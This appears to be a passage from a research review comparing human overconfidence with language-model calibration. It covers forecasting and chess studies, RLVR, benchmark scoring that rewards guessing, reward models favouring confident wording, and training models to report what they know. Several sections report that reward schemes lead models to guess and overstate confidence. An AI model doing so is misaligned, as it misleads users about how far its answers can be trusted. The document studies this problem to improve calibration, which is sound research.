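Marking answers as right or wrong seems to help people even less. In 2005 Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict from five clues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did. They predicted less accurately than the equation and remained highly overconfident. Feedback on outcomes and ordinary feedback on calibration did not reduce their overconfidence, but an enhanced form of calibration feedback did.

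*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar failure among 69 residents who diagnosed 12 cases. Residents who received feedback were no better calibrated overall than those who didn't. They were less confident when they were right (5.9 compared with 6.5 on the rating scale) but about equally confident when they were wrong (5.1 compared with 5.3). This breakdown was exploratory, but if the difference is real, feedback lowered the residents' confidence mainly in their correct diagnoses.

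### Three years of scored forecasts

The largest study of scored probabilities is Moore, Swift and colleagues' *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017). It covers 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions about world events. The organisers gave every forecast a Brier score and published rankings. The forecasters' confidence averaged 65.4%, and they were right 63.3% of the time. This is close to the calibration of weather forecasters, even though the organisers had chosen difficult questions.

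The researchers assigned people at random to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training in probability.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

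Because the assignment was random, we can credit the training with the improvement. The training more than halved overconfidence, mostly by lowering confidence, and the effect lasted the whole forecasting year.

However, people with three years of feedback in the competition were not measurably better calibrated than those with one, and calibration was good from the start. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to explain if feedback and experience were essential to good calibration.

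The scoring rule may have worked as an incentive. The forecasters knew from the first day that the Brier score would reward an honest probability, so they didn't need years of results to learn to report one. But the competition was also unusual in that its participants were well educated and highly motivated, and the form made them give a probability for every possible outcome, which tends to reduce overconfidence. The researchers didn't vary the scoring rule, so they couldn't measure how much it contributed.

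### Precise ratings that leave confidence unscored

Tournament chess players are overconfident, even though tournaments seem an ideal place to learn one's own ability. Every player has an Elo rating, a public number that rises and falls with her results and predicts how she will do against any other rated player. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. The players gave their current rating, estimated their true ability and predicted the results of imaginary ten-game matches (Workplace Insight, *Accurate feedback doesn't necessarily dent people's overconfidence*).

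The players put their ability 89 points above their rating on average, and expected to outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly two to one. A rating can lag behind a player who is improving, but after a year only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they claimed. Low-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top-rated players were calibrated. Regression to the mean could account for part of that pattern.

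Heck and colleagues conclude that overconfidence survives in an environment that should discourage it. But a chess rating measures only how well someone plays. A player who thinks her rating should be 89 points higher gains and loses the same points as if she had judged herself correctly. The study therefore shows that precise feedback on competence needn't produce an accurate view of it, but it doesn't test what would happen if players lost rating points for overconfidence. It also measures only how players judge their overall level, and someone who overrates herself may still know which positions she plays badly.

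### Tests that reward guessing

RLVR resembles a chess rating in this respect, because it normally rewards a right answer whatever the model's confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about benchmarks. Most of the influential ones give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores zero, so it should always guess. Developers who choose models by such scores will therefore favour those that guess, as some school exams favour students who never leave a blank.

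They propose that benchmarks state a threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain.

This argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. Under ordinary marking, a model that is 30% confident in an answer should still give it, but it can also report that confidence. The marking ignores this report, so it rewards neither accurate nor exaggerated confidence. Kalai and colleagues also argue that even a calibrated base model will produce some falsehoods, because it can't reliably distinguish true statements from plausible false ones about arbitrary facts that rarely appear in its training text. Fewer false answers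 therefore don't necessarily mean better calibration.

### How far the feedback explanation carries over

The human and machine results agree in one important way. People were well calibrated when their probabilities were scored with a proper scoring rule, but chess players with years of precise ratings were not. Models tend to be calibrated after pre-training, which uses a proper scoring rule, and overconfident after training that rewards only correctness. By this comparison, a base model resembles a weather forecaster more than a novice, because it has made an enormous number of predictions and been penalized for every misplaced probability.

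Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident, whereas marking people's answers right or wrong mostly fails to remove overconfidence they already have. Sharpening has no obvious counterpart in people, because a person can always choose the likelier answer and still say she is 70% sure.

People and models are more alike when it comes to stated confidence, which neither ordinary RLVR nor the chess rating system scores. Even there, they may still differ in how much feedback and training can improve their metacognition, as Steyvers and Peters suggest in work cited by Liu and colleagues.

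### Rewards for sounding sure

In a study published in 2005, Philip Tetlock found that political experts' forecasts were overconfident by 12 points on average, by more than 20 points for long-term outcomes in their own fields, and by about 3 points for short-term outcomes outside their fields. Moore and colleagues, who report these results, point out that experts who appear in the media or sell books have more to gain from bold claims than the people in their forecasting competition did. But Tetlock's comparison can't show that these rewards caused the difference between the last two figures, because the forecasts differed in length as well as in the experts' knowledge of the field.

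Listeners may have good reasons to like confident advice, because precise estimates are more useful and someone who sounds sure often knows more. Moore and colleagues also cite work suggesting that group discussion increases overconfidence when the most confident members have the most influence, but the teams in their own study became better calibrated. They suspect this was because the members were strangers who met online only to forecast, and had no need to impress each other or get along.

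In everyday life, people may also seldom learn that their judgements were wrong. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, argue that feedback is often late and incomplete, and often flattering because people like to affirm what others believe about themselves. They give the example of police officers, who grow more confident with experience that they can detect lies but seldom find out whether they were right. In their own studies, older people were more certain of their judgements when they expressed them as probabilities, though not when they gave ranges. In the first study, age was unrelated to accuracy. These studies compared people of different ages at one time, so the difference in certainty may reflect generation rather than ageing.

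The evidence from models is stronger because researchers can change the reward and retrain the model. When Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model that had favoured confident wording, the language model trained with it became better calibrated. None of the studies of advisers or pundits described here randomly changed what an audience rewards.

Reward models learn from human choices, so a human preference for confidence could itself cause a model's overconfidence. This would not require experts to become overconfident in the same way. The raters may not have had this preference, though. If confident responses in the training data were usually better, a reward model could learn to favour confidence from raters who cared only about quality.

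Social reward can't fully explain overconfidence in either people or models. RLVR models can still be very overconfident, even though they learn from a program that checks their answers rather than from people's reactions. People are overconfident in laboratories, where they gain little from sounding sure. In eight experiments, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) found participants almost uniformly overconfident, even after warning them that the tasks were difficult.

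### Confidence based on familiarity and apparent difficulty

A person who can't inspect her own knowledge directly may judge it by signs such as how hard a question looks or how familiar its terms sound. These signs are often useful, since people tend to know more about familiar things, but they can mislead, as when the students in Dunning's law class claimed to know invented legal concepts. More information can also make people overconfident. Moore and colleagues describe a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp in which psychologists read successive details of a patient's life and grew more confident in their judgements without becoming correspondingly more accurate. In Mei and colleagues' tests, o3-mini likewise grew more confident when it reasoned for longer about questions it kept getting wrong.

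Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own knowledge or only how difficult a question is for models in general. They asked 20 tuned models to say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, on subjects from general knowledge to law and mathematics, and then checked whether the models could.

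The models largely agreed on which general knowledge questions were hard. They differed mainly in how easy a question had to seem before they answered yes. A single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in their confidence.

The more direct test compared models in pairs. Suppose Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't. If such predictions are accurate, Claude should do better than Gemini on these questions. Moran and Whiting measured how well differences in prediction matched differences in performance with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when there is a perfect one. It averaged 0.04 on general knowledge and 0.03 on olympiad mathematics. Even this small relationship disappeared among models with similar overall accuracy.

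An easier set of mathematics problems appeared to be an exception, with an average of 0.07 that persisted among equally accurate models. But many reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, solved it before answering. The relationship was significant only in pairs where one model had been trained in reasoning and the other hadn't. Trying a problem is a sensible way to find out whether one can solve it, but Moran and Whiting wanted to measure a different kind of self-knowledge.

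They also asked selected models the same confidence question 20 times and compared each model's share of yes answers with the average answer across all the models. In six of seven cases, the average predicted a model's success better than the model's own share did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the average had an AUROC of 0.75 and the model's own share had 0.62.

The group's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging many opinions removes noise. A group can therefore predict a model's results better than the model does even if the model has some private knowledge. Yes-or-no answers also discard detail, and models trained on similar text know many of the same facts, so there are fewer individual differences to detect. The pairwise results are more persuasive, though noise in the answers would weaken those too. Some information about success was also available outside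 the models' answers. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier predicted success better than the model's own repeated answers did. It used features of the question and counted features such as "maybe" and "wait" in the model's reasoning.

### Training a model to say what it knows

If models rely on general difficulty because nothing has taught them to do better, training might help. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked tuned models a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. They measured how well the second reply predicted the first with

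$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f),$$

where $h$ is how often a model says yes when its answer is right, $f$ is how often it says yes when its answer is wrong, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Zero means that the replies carry no information, and 1 is a moderate score.

This measure identifies models that reply yes to almost everything. Gemini 3 Flash replied yes 96% of the time, and its replies matched its results on 90.7% of questions. Always replying yes would have matched on 92.7%, the share it answered correctly. It scored 0.68 on this measure, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

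Park and colleagues' training method, ESMA, makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. Each copy gets one point for answering a question correctly and another for accurately indicating whether it can. ESMA then moves the original weights towards those of the highest-scoring copies and repeats the process.

| Model | Score, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
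|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 → 0.93 | 43% → 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 → 1.02 | 36% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 → 0.94 | 50% → 61% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 → 0.92 | 47% → 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 → 0.89 | 54% → 56% |

The improvement also appeared in a format the training never used. When allowed to reply "I don't know" instead of answering, all three Qwen models were better at choosing when to do so.

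A model could score better by learning to recognise obscure questions, without assessing its own knowledge. To rule this out, the researchers first taught the smallest Qwen model half of a set of facts about fictional events, then trained it on ordinary trivia to judge what it knows. On the fictional questions, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.65 while its accuracy stayed at about 51%.

This result is less convincing than the score of 0.65 suggests. After the training, the model was right about whether it knew the answer on 48.97% of the fictional questions, while saying no every time would have been right on 48.91%. Unless the published figures are wrong, the model said no to nearly every question, and the score rests on very few yes replies. If the test included facts that the model had studied, recognising questions from training would also have helped it, and Park and colleagues wanted to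 exclude that kind of familiarity.

Moran and Whiting's pairwise test would be a good way to check what Park and colleagues' models learn from ESMA. If ESMA teaches self-knowledge, a trained model's replies should predict its own successes better than they predict the successes of an equally accurate model. If ESMA instead teaches the model to recognise hard questions, its replies should predict both models' successes about equally well.

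So people and models plausibly both rely on familiarity, but that alone doesn't explain why post-training damages calibration. A model that judges only general difficulty can still be calibrated if it sets its confidence at the right level. If it then learns more facts while its sense of difficulty stays the same, its accuracy will rise and its confidence won't, which should make it *less* overconfident. Familiarity would explain a loss of calibration only if training made questions feel familiar faster than it taught the answers. That may have happened to the law students. Neither study can show whether it happens in models, because both started from models that had already been post-trained.

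### Opposite starting points

The biggest obstacle to a shared explanation is that human novices are usually overconfident from the start, whereas base models often become overconfident only during post-training. An explanation of why overconfidence persists in people therefore doesn't necessarily explain how it arises in models.

This contrast comes partly from how researchers measure confidence. They ask people to state a number, but usually judge base models by answer probabilities or by agreement among samples. Base models also did badly when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them for percentages, although having them rate every option exaggerated the errors. To measure a person's confidence by sample agreement, researchers would have to ask her the same question several times, each time after she had forgotten her earlier answers, and count how often she gave the same answer.

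Studies of experts also usually compare different people, whereas researchers can test one model before and after training. The closest human equivalent is a training study that follows the same people, but few of these both teach a subject and measure calibration. In a study that comes close, Stone and Opel (2000) used two kinds of feedback to train people to judge slides of artworks, and examined calibration and discrimination separately.

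### An experiment that could show a shared cause

A fair test would put people and base models through the same training. The people would already be well calibrated on one kind of question, as experienced forecasters are, because others would have little calibration to lose. Both groups would then learn a new subject and state a probability with every answer. A random subset of learners would get points only for right answers, and the rest would get points from a proper scoring rule that also rewards correctness, like the one in RLCR.

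Let $O$ be average confidence minus accuracy, and $\Delta O$ its change during training. The effect of leaving confidence unscored is

$$E = \Delta O_{\text{correctness only}} - \Delta O_{\text{proper score}}.$$

If the feedback explanation holds, $E$ should be positive for both people and models, even when the two kinds of feedback produce equal gains in accuracy. The final test should use new questions and offer no points, because people who understand a scoring rule can change what they report without learning anything about their own knowledge. It should also measure agreement among repeated answers. If correctness-only training makes a model overconfident by that measure but leaves its stated probabilities calibrated, the training has made the model choose the same answers more consistently, and that effect should not be compared with people's stated confidence.

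Two additions would test the other explanations, social reward and familiarity. Some learners could earn points from judges who see their answers and stated probabilities but don't know which answers are right. If social reward is a shared cause, these points should raise confidence more than accuracy in both people and models. Other learners could read the names that appear in later questions without learning any of the facts. If familiarity is a shared cause, reading the names should be enough to raise confidence more than accuracy in both people and models.

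Researchers have already run parts of this experiment on models, mostly ones that had been through post-training. Running it on people is harder, because it requires calibrated volunteers who will spend many hours learning a subject under a scoring rule that may worsen their calibration.
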